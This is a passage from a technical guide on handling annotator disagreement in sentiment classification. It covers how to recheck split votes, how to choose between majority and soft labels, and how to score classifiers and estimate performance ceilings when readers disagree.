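Xu and colleagues cite this work as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25 percent of the disagreements. But the category behind that figure covers mistakes in the AI's answers, such as invented facts, that some annotators overlooked or minded less than others, rather than pure annotation error. It accounts for 14 percent of the disagreements in one set and 24 percent in the other. Nobody asked the annotators whether they stood by their votes, so the share of careless votes is unknown.

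The high rate of variation wouldn't transfer to sentiment anyway. Preferences between answers are a matter of taste, but a sentiment label normally records what a text conveys, and readers can get that wrong.

### Working through a disputed review

A developer can combine these methods into a procedure for reviews that have split votes or that a detector has flagged:

1. **Check the work.** Look for long runs of one label and for annotators who disagree with everyone. Replace their votes and see whether the split remains.
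2. **Ask again.** After a few weeks, have the same annotators label the review again and write a reason, without seeing any other votes. A label that someone withdraws because of a mistake they can name is a label error.
3. **Share the reasons.** Show the annotators one another's reasons without names, along with any background knowledge that bears on the text. If one side now sees what it missed and gives way, the review is difficult.
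4. **Try a rule.** If both sides hold their ground, write a rule that would decide the case and give it to new annotators. If they agree, the review was ambiguous under the old codebook, and the developer should relabel similar reviews under the new one.
5. **See who is on each side.** If no rule works, or the project has no reason to prefer one, compare votes across many reviews. If the same kinds of people keep taking the same side, the developer has to decide whose reading matters. If not, the review is simply ambiguous, and its label should show that.

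In step 2, a changed label is not enough to show that the annotator has withdrawn the first one. People often contradict their own earlier labels on contentious texts, and someone who finds both labels reasonable may well pick a different one each time. An annotator who explains the change by saying "I missed the word 'not'" is withdrawing the first label, while an explanation like "it could go either way" is evidence of ambiguity.

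In step 3, if the deciding information is in the text or is common knowledge, a better classifier could find the answer. If it is something the classifier will never have, such as the author's star rating, the review stays ambiguous for that classifier.

Step 4 needs new annotators because the original ones have already read one another's reasons. The political scientists who rewrote their own codebook had a similar problem, because they already knew the texts.

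Three invented reviews show where the procedure can stop.

Four annotators label the review "No complaints at all, except that we only booked one night" positive, and one labels it negative. When asked again, the dissenter labels it positive and explains that they had stopped reading at "complaints". The negative vote was a label error, and the developer removes it.

Five annotators label the review "Great spot to finish a novel while you wait for your starter." Three vote positive and two negative, and weeks later all five repeat their votes. Then they read one another's reasons, one of which is that the food must have taken hours, and the three who voted positive change their votes. The review is therefore difficult, and its gold label changes to negative, against the original majority. A developer who stopped after the repeat vote in step 2 would have concluded that the review was ambiguous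 because all five annotators had kept to their answers.

Suppose five annotators label the review "Exactly like every other branch." Two vote positive because people go to a chain for what they already know, two vote neutral because the sentence only makes a comparison, and one votes negative because the writer sounds bored. After reading each other's reasons, all five keep their labels but accept that the others make sense. A rule to label only stated opinions would make the review neutral, and new annotators could apply it easily. The rule would suit a company that only wants to pass clear complaints to its staff. A company that wants to know how the review strikes potential customers would lose that information under the rule. It should instead collect more votes and check whether the positive ones come mainly from people who already eat at the chain.

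## Deciding what to do with split reviews in training

Rechecking disputed reviews removes some wrong votes, but other reviews stay split, so a developer has to decide what a classifier should learn from them. The table shows six options applied to the DynaSent sentence about the waitress who helped a diner choose from the traditional menu. Three workers labeled it positive and two neutral.

| Option | What enters training | Reading of the split it assumes | What it loses |
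|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the review | Nothing | The votes are too unreliable to learn from | All practice on reviews like this one |
| Keep the majority label | Positive | One label is right and the majority found it | The two neutral votes |
| Add a class | "Disputed" | Disputed reviews have something in common that a classifier can learn | Which labels were in dispute |
| Repeat the review once per vote | Five copies, three positive and two neutral | Every vote is a reasonable reading | Who cast each vote |
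| Train on a soft label | 60% positive, 40% neutral | Every vote is a reasonable reading | Who cast each vote |
| Model each annotator | Each worker's own label | Each annotator reads in a consistent way of their own | Annotators with too few labels to learn from |

The last three options keep every vote, including the careless ones. One annotator misread "No complaints at all, except that we only booked one night" as negative. Unless the developer removes that vote first, a soft label trains the classifier to give the review a 20 percent chance of being negative.

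### Dropping split reviews

The case for dropping split reviews is that they can make a classifier worse on reviews that nobody disputes. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and that each annotator labels hard items by coin flip. Random slips do little harm, because the classifier also trains on many correct labels for similar texts. Hard items probably resemble one another, though. If annotators label sarcastic reviews by coin flip, there won't be enough correctly labeled ones to outweigh the wrong ones.

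In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) calculated how large hard case bias can get, meaning the share of easy test items that a classifier gets wrong because of hard items in its training data. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 training reviews are hard. Chance alone can give one label a lead of about 77 among them (two standard deviations, or 2 × √1,500). If the hard reviews sit close to the boundary between positive and negative, a classifier that minimizes its training mistakes will move the boundary to gain those 77, even if it then gets nearly as many easy reviews wrong. Those errors would be just under 1 percent of the 8,500 easy reviews, and the percentage shrinks as the collection grows. For the voted perceptron, an older algorithm that adjusts its boundary after each mistake, they argue that the percentage doesn't shrink. Both results describe a worst case,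 in which the hard items lie where they do the most harm.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) found a smaller effect in *Difficult Cases*. Twenty students read ten texts and marked which words were related in meaning to earlier words. A word counted as easy if at least 17 students marked it as related or at least 18 marked it as unrelated, and as hard if a smaller majority of at least 60 percent agreed. The researchers trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of easy and hard words, 25 times each.

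| Training items | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy, plus 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Easy and all hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding all the hard items lowered scores on easy items by 1.7 points and raised scores on hard items by 1.1. With easy and hard items in the proportions found in the data, the net loss is about half a point. Training on easy items also gave better results on hard items than training on hard items did. After training on hard items alone, the classifier labeled every item "unrelated" in 24 of the 25 runs.

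The classifier had only two features, one based on a dictionary and the other on which words occur in similar contexts. The dictionary linked "deck" to "buy" because both have a slang sense connected with crime, while most annotators saw no relation. Training on such cases made the classifier give the dictionary feature less weight, so it missed easy pairs such as "stall" and "market". A current language model has far more information about each word, so it may learn from the hard cases without changing its answers on the easy ones.

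Dropping disputed items doesn't remove all the hard ones. If two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, up to 125 of the 900 could be hard under Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's coin-flip model. If five annotators label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, only about 5 percent of the 660 could be hard.

Dropping split reviews can also skew the classes. In Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' data, unanimous tweets were objective much more often than disputed ones, so training only on the unanimous tweets would leave far fewer positive and negative examples.

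### Keeping the majority label

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether annotators label disputed items at random. Five crowdworkers labeled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The researchers trained BERT on separate sets of 900 tweets for each level of agreement, half of them offensive. On a test set covering all levels, BERT reached an F1 of 0.639 when trained on tweets with 3-2 splits, and 0.505 when trained on the same tweets with random labels. The majority label on a 3-2 tweet therefore carries information.

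They then compared mixtures of training data on each kind of test tweet:

| Training tweets | Number | F1 on 5-0 tweets | F1 on 4-1 tweets | F1 on 3-2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 900 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 5-0 and 4-1 | 1,800 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 3-2 | 900 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Adding the 4-1 tweets helped most on the 3-2 tweets, where F1 rose from 0.552 to 0.574. Some of this gain may come from doubling the training set, but more data doesn't always help. Adding 900 tweets with 3-2 votes to the unanimous ones lowered F1 on the whole test set from 0.746 to 0.723, while adding the 4-1 tweets raised it to 0.755.

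A likely reason is that the majority label is much less reliable for a 3-2 vote than for a 4-1 vote, as in the invented set of 1,000 reviews. Keeping the majority label on 3-2 items therefore adds many wrong labels, and those labels, rather than the texts, may cause the harm. Neither Leonardelli and colleagues nor Beigman Klebanov and Beigman trained on the same items with soft labels, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

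The best-known argument for keeping unclear texts in sentiment training comes from Koppel and Schler (2006). In *The Importance of Neutral Examples for Learning Sentiment*, they reported that adding neutral examples to the training data made a classifier better even at telling positive from negative.

This is compatible with hard case bias because Koppel and Schler's neutral texts had a label that fitted them. A classifier trained on "The book is 972 pages long" with a neutral label learns that "book" and "pages" carry no sentiment, so it relies on other words to choose between positive and negative. If the only classes are positive and negative, and annotators label the sentence positive by three votes to two, the classifier learns to associate page counts with praise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's hard items were likewise forced into one of two classes on weak evidence. Neutral reviews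 that readers agree on therefore belong in the training data, and a split review needs a target that reflects the split.

### Adding a class for disputed reviews

A developer could label every split review "disputed" and train the classifier to recognize that class. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues tried something similar with their "complicated" tweets and had little success. In Leonardelli and colleagues' preliminary tests, BERT also did poorly, both at separating ambiguous tweets from the rest and at sorting tweets into offensive, not offensive and ambiguous.

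Readers disagree about reviews for unrelated reasons, such as missing context, a rhetorical question or a gap in the codebook, so the texts in a class of split reviews have little in common. A "mixed" class, made up of reviews that most readers agree contain both praise and blame, has a recognizable feature that a classifier can learn from reliable labels.

### What the loss does with a three-to-two vote

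The remaining options are easier to compare by looking at how a classifier learns. It gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes the scores to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy:

L = −Σ t_k log p_k

Here p_k is the probability that the classifier gives label k, and t_k is the target. A majority label sets the target to 1 for that label and 0 for the others. A soft label sets the targets to the vote shares. If z_k is the score for label k, the gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus the target:

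∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

Training lowers a score whose gradient is positive and raises a score whose gradient is negative.

Suppose the classifier gives the waitress sentence a probability of 0.80 for positive, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. If the developer repeats the sentence once per vote, three copies have a gradient of 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 for positive, and two have a gradient of 0.80 − 0 = 0.80. The average is:

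(3 × (−0.20) + 2 × 0.80) / 5 = 0.20

The soft label gives the same result in one step, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

| Label | Predicted probability | Gradient, separate votes (average) | Gradient, soft label | Gradient, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training on separate votes is equivalent to training on soft labels, whatever probabilities the classifier starts with, because the five votes' targets average to the vote shares. But if each copy counts as a full example, a review with five votes gets five times the weight of a review with one, so the developer should divide each copy's loss by the review's number of votes. Results can still differ in practice, because training usually shuffles the copies and updates the classifier between them.

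The classifier is already more confident in "positive" than the readers are, so the soft label lowers its score for positive, while the majority label raises it further. With the majority label, the gradient reaches zero only when the probability of positive is 1, whereas with the soft label it reaches zero when the classifier predicts 60 percent positive and 40 percent neutral.

A classifier learns from similar reviews together, so single votes can still teach it how readers divide. Suppose a training set contains many similar reviews that 60 percent of readers would each call positive. With one vote per review, 60 percent of the labels are positive, so a classifier that can't tell these reviews apart learns the right proportion. With the majority of five votes, 68 percent of the labels are positive, and with the majority of 21 votes, 83 percent. Collecting more votes but keeping only the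 majority label therefore makes the classifier more overconfident about how readers divide, though better at naming the more popular label.

### Soft labels and separate votes compared with other methods

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that classifiers should be trained on soft labels because their output is already a distribution over labels. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, comparing 14 training methods on six collections. These covered hate speech, offensive language, misogyny, textual inference, the moral values expressed in comments, and the areas of law that apply to a legal problem. None of the collections covers positive and negative sentiment. They trained smaller models related to BERT and, for the English collections, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

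Scoring each combination of dataset and model with six measures gave 78 comparisons. Separate votes and soft labels each beat the majority label in 68 of them. They generally did as well as or better than more complex methods, including some that trained directly on the measures used for scoring. One of the weakest methods counted each label a disputed item had received only once, so a 4-1 vote and a 3-2 vote had the same effect. Another trained the model only on the vote to which it assigned the highest probability.

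Soft labels are less useful than their 68 wins suggest for someone who needs a single label per review. Four of the six measures compare the model's output with the vote shares, which favors a model trained on vote shares. Kurniawan and colleagues list the comparisons that soft labels did not win, so we can count the wins separately for each kind of measure. Soft labels beat the majority label in 50 of 52 comparisons on vote shares, but in only 18 of 26 on accuracy and ordinary F1.

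Training Llama 3 on each vote separately tended to work better than training it on soft labels, especially on the inference items with 100 votes each. Training longer on soft labels did not close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from being free to fit one vote at a time. Using separate votes takes much more computing, since 100 votes per item make the training set 100 times larger.

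Some of the apparent benefit of soft labels may come from corrected labels. Collecting new votes often changes the majority label too, so comparing the new soft labels with the old labels mixes the two effects. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated them in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* by training small networks on the old labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The new labels came from about six people per image, who judged handwritten or computer-generated digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

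On computer-generated digits that people labeled unanimously, the best network gained 14.8 points of accuracy from the corrected majority labels and another 4.0 from the soft labels. On the disputed ones, it gained 4.4 points from each. On the handwritten digits, where the old labels were already good, correcting the labels added almost nothing and soft labels added between 1 and 5 points, often little more than the variation between training runs.

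Soft labels helped more with calibration, meaning how well the classifier's probabilities match the uncertainty they should express. Pavlovic and colleagues measured this by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities equal the vote shares. On disputed handwritten digits, the divergence fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. They caution that the results may not apply to language, but a developer can copy the design by including the new majority labels in any comparison.

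Results on text are mixed:

- Ohman and Koufakou trained models on their emotion labels for sentences from Hemingway's novel. Soft targets fitted the annotators' uncertainty better and narrowed the gap in F1 between soft and single labels. Emotion is the closest of these tasks to sentiment.
- *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a step unstated. With soft labels, a model found 70.6 percent of the most disputed class, compared with 60.8 percent with majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the vote shares may not explain the whole gain.
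- *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels on sexism in Arabic comments. The models matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they treated more comments as contested than the annotators did.

The Arabic result has the same pattern as hard case bias, with a gain on disputed items and a loss on easy ones, so soft labels don't necessarily prevent it. The models were also poor at identifying contested comments, beating a simple word-counting baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08 in AUC.

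For sentiment, the most direct evidence is still the small but consistent gain that Potts and colleagues got by training on all five DynaSent votes.

### Rewarding a language model for matching the votes

Developers can also train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write out a probability for each label, and rewarded it as follows:

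reward = H × (1 − D)

D is the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, from 0 to 1. H is the entropy of the votes, divided by its largest possible value. With three labels, H is 0.61 for a 3-2 vote, 0.46 for a 4-1 vote and 0 for a unanimous one. The aim is to make the model learn most from the most ambiguous items.

| Training on ChaosNLI | Distance from vote shares (lower is better) | F1 |
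|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.473 |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Reward for matching vote shares | 0.192 | 0.686 |
| The same, weighted by entropy | 0.181 | 0.758 |

Rewarding the majority label raised F1 but left the model further from the vote shares than it was without training, as expected from the gradient, which pushes the model towards certainty. Most of the reduction in that distance came from rewarding the model for matching the votes, and the weighting added little.

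The weighting's effect on F1 is hard to explain. The training method, GRPO, takes the rewards for all the answers to a question, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their standard deviation. H is the same for all answers to a question, so it multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation and nearly cancels out. By the published formulas, a 3-2 item should therefore count about as much as a 4-1 item, and only unanimous items, whose rewards are all zero, should have no effect on training. Few ChaosNLI items are unanimous across 100 votes, so the rise in F1 from 0.686 to 0.758 may reflect chance variation between runs or some detail of the implementation.

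Wu and colleagues also tested emotion recognition on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. F1 was 0.591 with the majority reward and 0.589 with the full method, but the full method was closer to the vote shares. The weighted version was slightly further from the vote shares than the unweighted one (0.465 against 0.449).

Even if the weighting worked as intended, it would be risky on reviews with only five votes. Most 4-1 reviews in the invented set were clear ones with one stray vote. Training only on split reviews would give those stray votes more influence than they have in the data.

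### Modeling each annotator

The most detailed option is to predict what each annotator would say. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a common design, applied to about 20,000 posts with three labels each. One shared BERT model processes the text. Only the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts get their own output layer, which is trained only on their labels. The developer can average the predictions to estimate the vote shares, or look at the predictions for particular annotators.

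In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) compared this approach with soft labels on two collections. They scored the results by cross-entropy against the votes, so lower is better.

| | Hate speech: anonymous annotators, 7,000 training tweets | Abuse in chatbot conversations: eight known annotators, 2,501 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with soft labels | 0.76 | 0.98 |
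| Separate BERT models for each set of labels | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Separate Llama 2 models for each set of labels | 1.24 | 0.62 |

A changing group of five out of 20 people voted on the hate speech tweets, so no model could learn one person's habits. On the chatbot conversations, each model learned from one known annotator. The collections also differ in size, subject and number of labels, so this comparison can't show how much of the reversal comes from knowing the annotators.

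Modeling individual annotators makes sense only if each one labels consistently. Workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study contradicted themselves on contentious sentiment tweets nearly as often as they contradicted each other, so there is little individual habit to learn. The German tweets that Mozetič and colleagues collected suit this approach better, because annotators were fairly consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other. The developer should first check whether those annotators were following different rules by mistake, because the model would learn the mistakes too.

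### Choosing a training target

The choice depends on where the labels come from, how many votes there are and what the classifier is for. The table applies once the developer has removed the label errors found on rechecking.

| Labels available | Intended use | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Author's rating only | Predict satisfaction | The rating, including the middle of the scale |
| One reader per review | Any | That reader's label, with spare money spent on more reviews |
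| Two to four readers | Any | Soft labels, since a tie has no majority |
| Five to ten readers, prescriptive codebook | One label per review, such as routing complaints to staff | Majority label for 5-0 and 4-1 votes; more votes or a new rule for 3-2 reviews, and drop those that stay unresolved |
| Five to ten readers, descriptive codebook | Probabilities, or warnings that readers may differ | Soft labels |
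| Twenty or more readers | Predict how an audience will divide | Soft labels, or separate votes for a large model if the cost allows |
| Known annotators with many labels each and high self-agreement | Predict how particular people or groups read | One output per annotator |

Author ratings and reader labels should not be combined into one soft label. If four readers call a review positive and its author gave it two stars, a combined label of 80% positive describes neither how the readers divided nor how the author felt.

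A few votes per item are often enough for soft labels. Kohli's model got most of its improvement in matching vote shares with five votes, and Pavlovic and colleagues saw clear gains in calibration starting at about six.

Since so little of the evidence concerns sentiment, a developer with five or more votes per review should first run a small comparison of three versions of the same classifier on the same test reviews. One version is trained without the 3-2 reviews, one with their majority labels and one with soft labels. The developer should score unanimous and split reviews separately, because a gain on one group can hide a loss on the other. Each version should also be trained several times with different random seeds, since many of the differences in these experiments were only one or two points.

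## Scoring a classifier when readers disagree

When a developer compares versions of a classifier on split reviews, the choice of scoring rule can change which version scores highest. A score is also hard to interpret without the ceiling, the best score any classifier could reach against the same labels.

### How high a score can go

Suppose a test set has two labels, positive and negative. Readers are unanimous on 60 percent of the reviews, divide 80 to 20 on 25 percent, and divide 60 to 40 on the remaining 15 percent. The best strategy for a classifier is to give the more popular label every time. If we check each answer against one reader chosen at random, the classifier matches this often:

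0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.89

Two random readers agree with each other less often. On an 80-20 review they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on a 60-40 review with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Over the whole set:

0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 0.85

A classifier that always predicts the majority label scores higher than individual readers, who sometimes choose the minority label. Agreement between annotators is therefore not an upper limit on a classifier's score, although researchers often treat it as one.

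The ceiling also depends on what supplies the gold labels, since a majority of five votes is sometimes the less popular label.

| Gold label | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| One random reader | 89% |
| Majority of five readers | 94% |
| The more popular label among all readers | 100% |

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether a classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random, with a positive label more likely when one feature of the item was higher. A simple classifier learned from 1,000 of their labels, 500 from each. Its F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while their F1 against each other was 0.58.

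They also tried giving the annotators different thresholds for calling an item positive, making them more consistent, and hiding from the classifier a feature that the annotators used. When the classifier always gave its best guess, it scored above the annotators' agreement with each other in 26 of 27 settings. It scored lower only when the annotators were very consistent, shared a threshold and relied heavily on the hidden feature. Different thresholds widened the gap in the classifier's favor, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. This may be what happened with the German tweets that Mozetič and colleagues collected, where the annotators seemed to follow different rules and the classifier scored above their agreement.

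Agreement between annotators is still a useful warning, since it had a correlation of 0.48 with the classifier's score across the first set of simulations. But a developer who stops improving a classifier once its score matches the annotators' agreement may be stopping too early.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

In practice, nobody knows how all readers would divide on each review, so the ceiling has to be estimated from the votes. The obvious estimate is the share of votes for each review's top label, averaged over all reviews. With few votes, this estimate is too high. Three readers of a 60-40 review will be unanimous 28 percent of the time, and the average share for the top label will be 0.76 instead of 0.60. In the example above, the estimated ceiling would be about 92 percent with three votes per review and about 91 percent with five, although the true ceiling is 89 percent.

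Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied this problem on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, which average 3.41 annotators each. Few votes make comments look clearer than they are, and careless votes make them look more disputed. Inoshita applied several corrections for both effects and compared the results with the errors of a RoBERTa classifier. With the labels grouped into seven categories, the classifier disagreed with a random annotator on 39 percent of comments.

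Depending on the correction, the estimated share of those errors that were unavoidable ranges from 38 to 103 percent. A share above 100 percent would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score, so the highest estimates must be wrong. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

The ceiling also varies by label. Inoshita estimated how often the best possible classifier would wrongly predict whether a random annotator would apply each label. The error rate was 0.3 percent for grief and 21.8 percent for neutral. Much of the gap exists because annotators rarely choose grief. Annotators chose neutral about 26 percent of the time, so a classifier that never predicted neutral would be wrong equally often. By this estimate, the best possible classifier would be wrong only slightly less often.

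A developer should therefore report a range for the ceiling instead of one number. Splitting the annotators also helps, with one group's votes used to choose the likely popular label and the other's to check it, so that the same stray votes don't both set and confirm the ceiling. For measures whose ceiling has no simple formula, such as F1, *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) proposes simulating systems from the annotators' votes and scoring them with that measure.

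### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy uses only a classifier's top label. Suppose readers of a review split 60 to 40 in favor of positive. A classifier that gives positive a probability of 0.95 gets the same accuracy on this review as one that gives it 0.60, but only the 0.60 matches the share of readers who chose positive.

A soft score compares the classifier's probabilities with the label distribution. The simplest is overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two numbers for each label. The prediction of 0.95 and 0.05 has an overlap of 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the prediction of 0.60 and 0.40 has an overlap of 1. Other common choices are cross-entropy, which developers also use as a training loss, and Jensen-Shannon distance. If p is the label distribution, q the prediction and m their average, the Jensen-Shannon distance is:

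√( ½ Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k / m_k) )

The table scores four predictions for the 60-40 review. Higher is better for overlap, and lower is better for the other two.

| Probability of positive, negative | Top label | Overlap | Cross-entropy (bits) | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | Matches majority | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | Does not match | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
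| 0.95, 0.05 | Matches majority | 0.65 | 1.77 | 0.37 |
| 1.00, 0.00 | Matches majority | 0.60 | Infinite | 0.49 |

Cross-entropy has two drawbacks as a score. If a classifier even once assigns zero probability to a label that a reader chose, its average over the whole test set is infinite. The best possible score also varies by review, from 0 when readers are unanimous to 0.97 bits here. Subtracting the entropy of the votes fixes the second problem and gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

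*Distributions In, Distributions Out* warns against reversing the roles of votes and prediction in this divergence, arguing that the reversed version is lowest when the classifier puts all its probability on the top label. That is true of reversed cross-entropy but not of the reversed divergence. For votes of 60, 30 and 10 percent, predicting 100 percent for the top label gives a reversed divergence of 0.74 bits, while a perfect match gives 0.

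Nie and colleagues preferred Jensen-Shannon distance for ChaosNLI because it gives the same result whichever distribution comes first and always lies between 0 and 1. Some papers instead report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance. For the 0.95 prediction, the divergence is 0.14 and the distance is 0.37, so a report should state which it uses.

Like pairwise agreement and entropy, overlap treats all labels as equally different. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on learning from disagreement, uses Wasserstein distance for ordered labels, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If every reader calls a review positive, a prediction of 0.6 positive and 0.4 neutral is 0.4 away, and a prediction of 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative is 0.8 away. Overlap is safer when the labels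 include "mixed", which has no obvious place on the scale from negative to positive.

Soft scores have ceilings too. With five votes per review, a classifier that predicted the exact split among all readers would have an average overlap of 0.83 on 60-40 reviews, because the shares among five votes often differ from the true shares. Across the example set, its average overlap would be about 0.94.

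Soft scores also favor classifiers trained on soft labels, as in the tests by Kurniawan and colleagues. To compare models more fairly, Kohli also reports a measure that none of them was trained on, the correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy. Plank recommends reporting accuracy and soft scores together.

### Why ordinary calibration misleads

Developers often check a classifier's probabilities by testing its calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 90 percent of the reviews to which it assigns a top probability of 0.9. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, developers group reviews by top probability, find the gap between average top probability and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

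Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this check fails when "right" means matching the majority label. Take a classifier that reports exactly how readers divide in the example set. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent in every group. But its top probability is only 0.8 on the 80-20 reviews and 0.6 on the 60-40 reviews, so its calibration error is:

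0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.11

A classifier that gave the same top labels with a probability of 1 on every review would have an error of 0, even though its probabilities would show none of the disagreement among readers.

Baan and colleagues found the same thing on the part of ChaosNLI drawn from SNLI. Predictions equal to the human vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. They then applied temperature scaling, a common method that divides a classifier's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares (1 minus the overlap) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Temperature scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

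They recommend measuring that distance on each item and looking at the spread of the distances. To estimate a realistic target, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated those as a prediction and scored it against all 100. RoBERTa's predictions were often much further from the full vote than these samples were, with or without temperature scaling.

Ordinary calibration shows only how often a classifier will match the majority label. To learn how often it will match a single reader, a developer can use the same formula but check each probability against individual votes. A classifier whose probabilities equal the true share of readers choosing each label then has an expected calibration error of 0.

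### Matching readers and making good decisions

In the table of four predictions, the prediction of 0.60 negative had better soft scores than the prediction of 0.95 positive, although only the second chose the majority label. A company that sends negative reviews to its complaints team acts on the label. For this reason, Kang and Mussmann object in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) that soft scores measure how well a model matches the human distribution, not how well it decides.

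They propose scoring decisions, but counting mistakes on clear items more heavily. For two labels, the cost of a mistake is the size of:

Δ = ln( (votes for yes + 1) / (votes for no + 1) )

The score, called normalized excess cost, is the total cost of the classifier's mistakes divided by the total cost if it got every review wrong. With five votes per review, a mistake has a cost of 1.79 on a 5-0 review, 0.92 on a 4-1 review and 0.29 on a 3-2 review. One mistake on a 5-0 review therefore counts as much as about six mistakes on 3-2 reviews.

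Kang and Mussmann tested this on four real datasets, including 1.8 million online comments that annotators had judged toxic or not. On the comments, a word-counting model had an error rate of 5.3 percent but an excess cost of only 1.8 percent, because most of its mistakes were on disputed comments. On a set of plant photographs, where the costs came from a language model's confidence ratings, the error rate was 11.7 percent and the excess cost was 10.4 percent. The new score ranked methods in nearly the same order as the error rate did (rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98). Weighting the training examples by cost did not help consistently.

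The score also depends on the formula for the costs. Replacing the log formula with an entropy-based one cut the toxic-comment figure from 1.8 to 0.9 percent.

For sentiment, the main danger is that these costs could hide poor performance on neutral reviews, since mistakes on neutral text will count for little if readers disagree most about it. Kang and Mussmann found a similar effect on the toxic comments. The rarer class tended to be more disputed, and excess cost had almost no correlation with a score that emphasizes finding that class. They also warn that calling disputed cases "low-cost" could excuse poor performance on text about groups that few annotators belong to.

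Reader disagreement is a poor guide to how much an error matters when the consequences are known. Suppose missing a complaint costs a company five times as much as sending a harmless review to the complaints team. The company should send the team any review whose probability of being a complaint is above 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17 percent, including one that only 40 percent of readers consider a complaint. This rule requires reliable probabilities, so soft scores still matter indirectly for decisions.

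### What to report

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used different measures depending on how much people agreed. They had models answer five yes-or-no questions about 300 TikTok posts on a German state election. They reported F1 against the majority label for the two questions with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667, and soft scores for the other three.

Of the three Qwen models, the one with 72 billion parameters had the best F1 on both high-agreement questions. The 7-billion-parameter model came closer to the annotators on one disputed question, whether a post was intolerant, but the 72-billion-parameter model did best on the other two. This is weak evidence that larger models do worse on disputed questions.

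Ruiz and colleagues sorted whole questions, which leaves disputed posts among the high-agreement ones. A sentiment test set usually has a single question, so a developer should sort the individual reviews instead, preferably by a different set of votes from the one that supplies the gold labels. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues recommended publishing every vote and scoring each level of agreement separately. A useful report would also include:

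- overlap as well as accuracy at each level, with the number of reviews and the estimated ceiling beside each figure;
- precision and recall for neutral and mixed as separate classes, and an explanation of how the scoring treats mixed reviews if the classifier has no such label;
- a margin of error for each group, since an accuracy of 65 percent on 150 split reviews could be off by about 8 points either way;
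- an anonymous code for each annotator beside the votes, and the codebook.

James also recommends confidence intervals for the agreement figures. With the annotator codes, other researchers can look for careless annotators, recalculate the ceiling or apply a different scoring rule. If money is short, Baan and colleagues suggest collecting several votes per item on at least a small test set.

### Letting the classifier abstain

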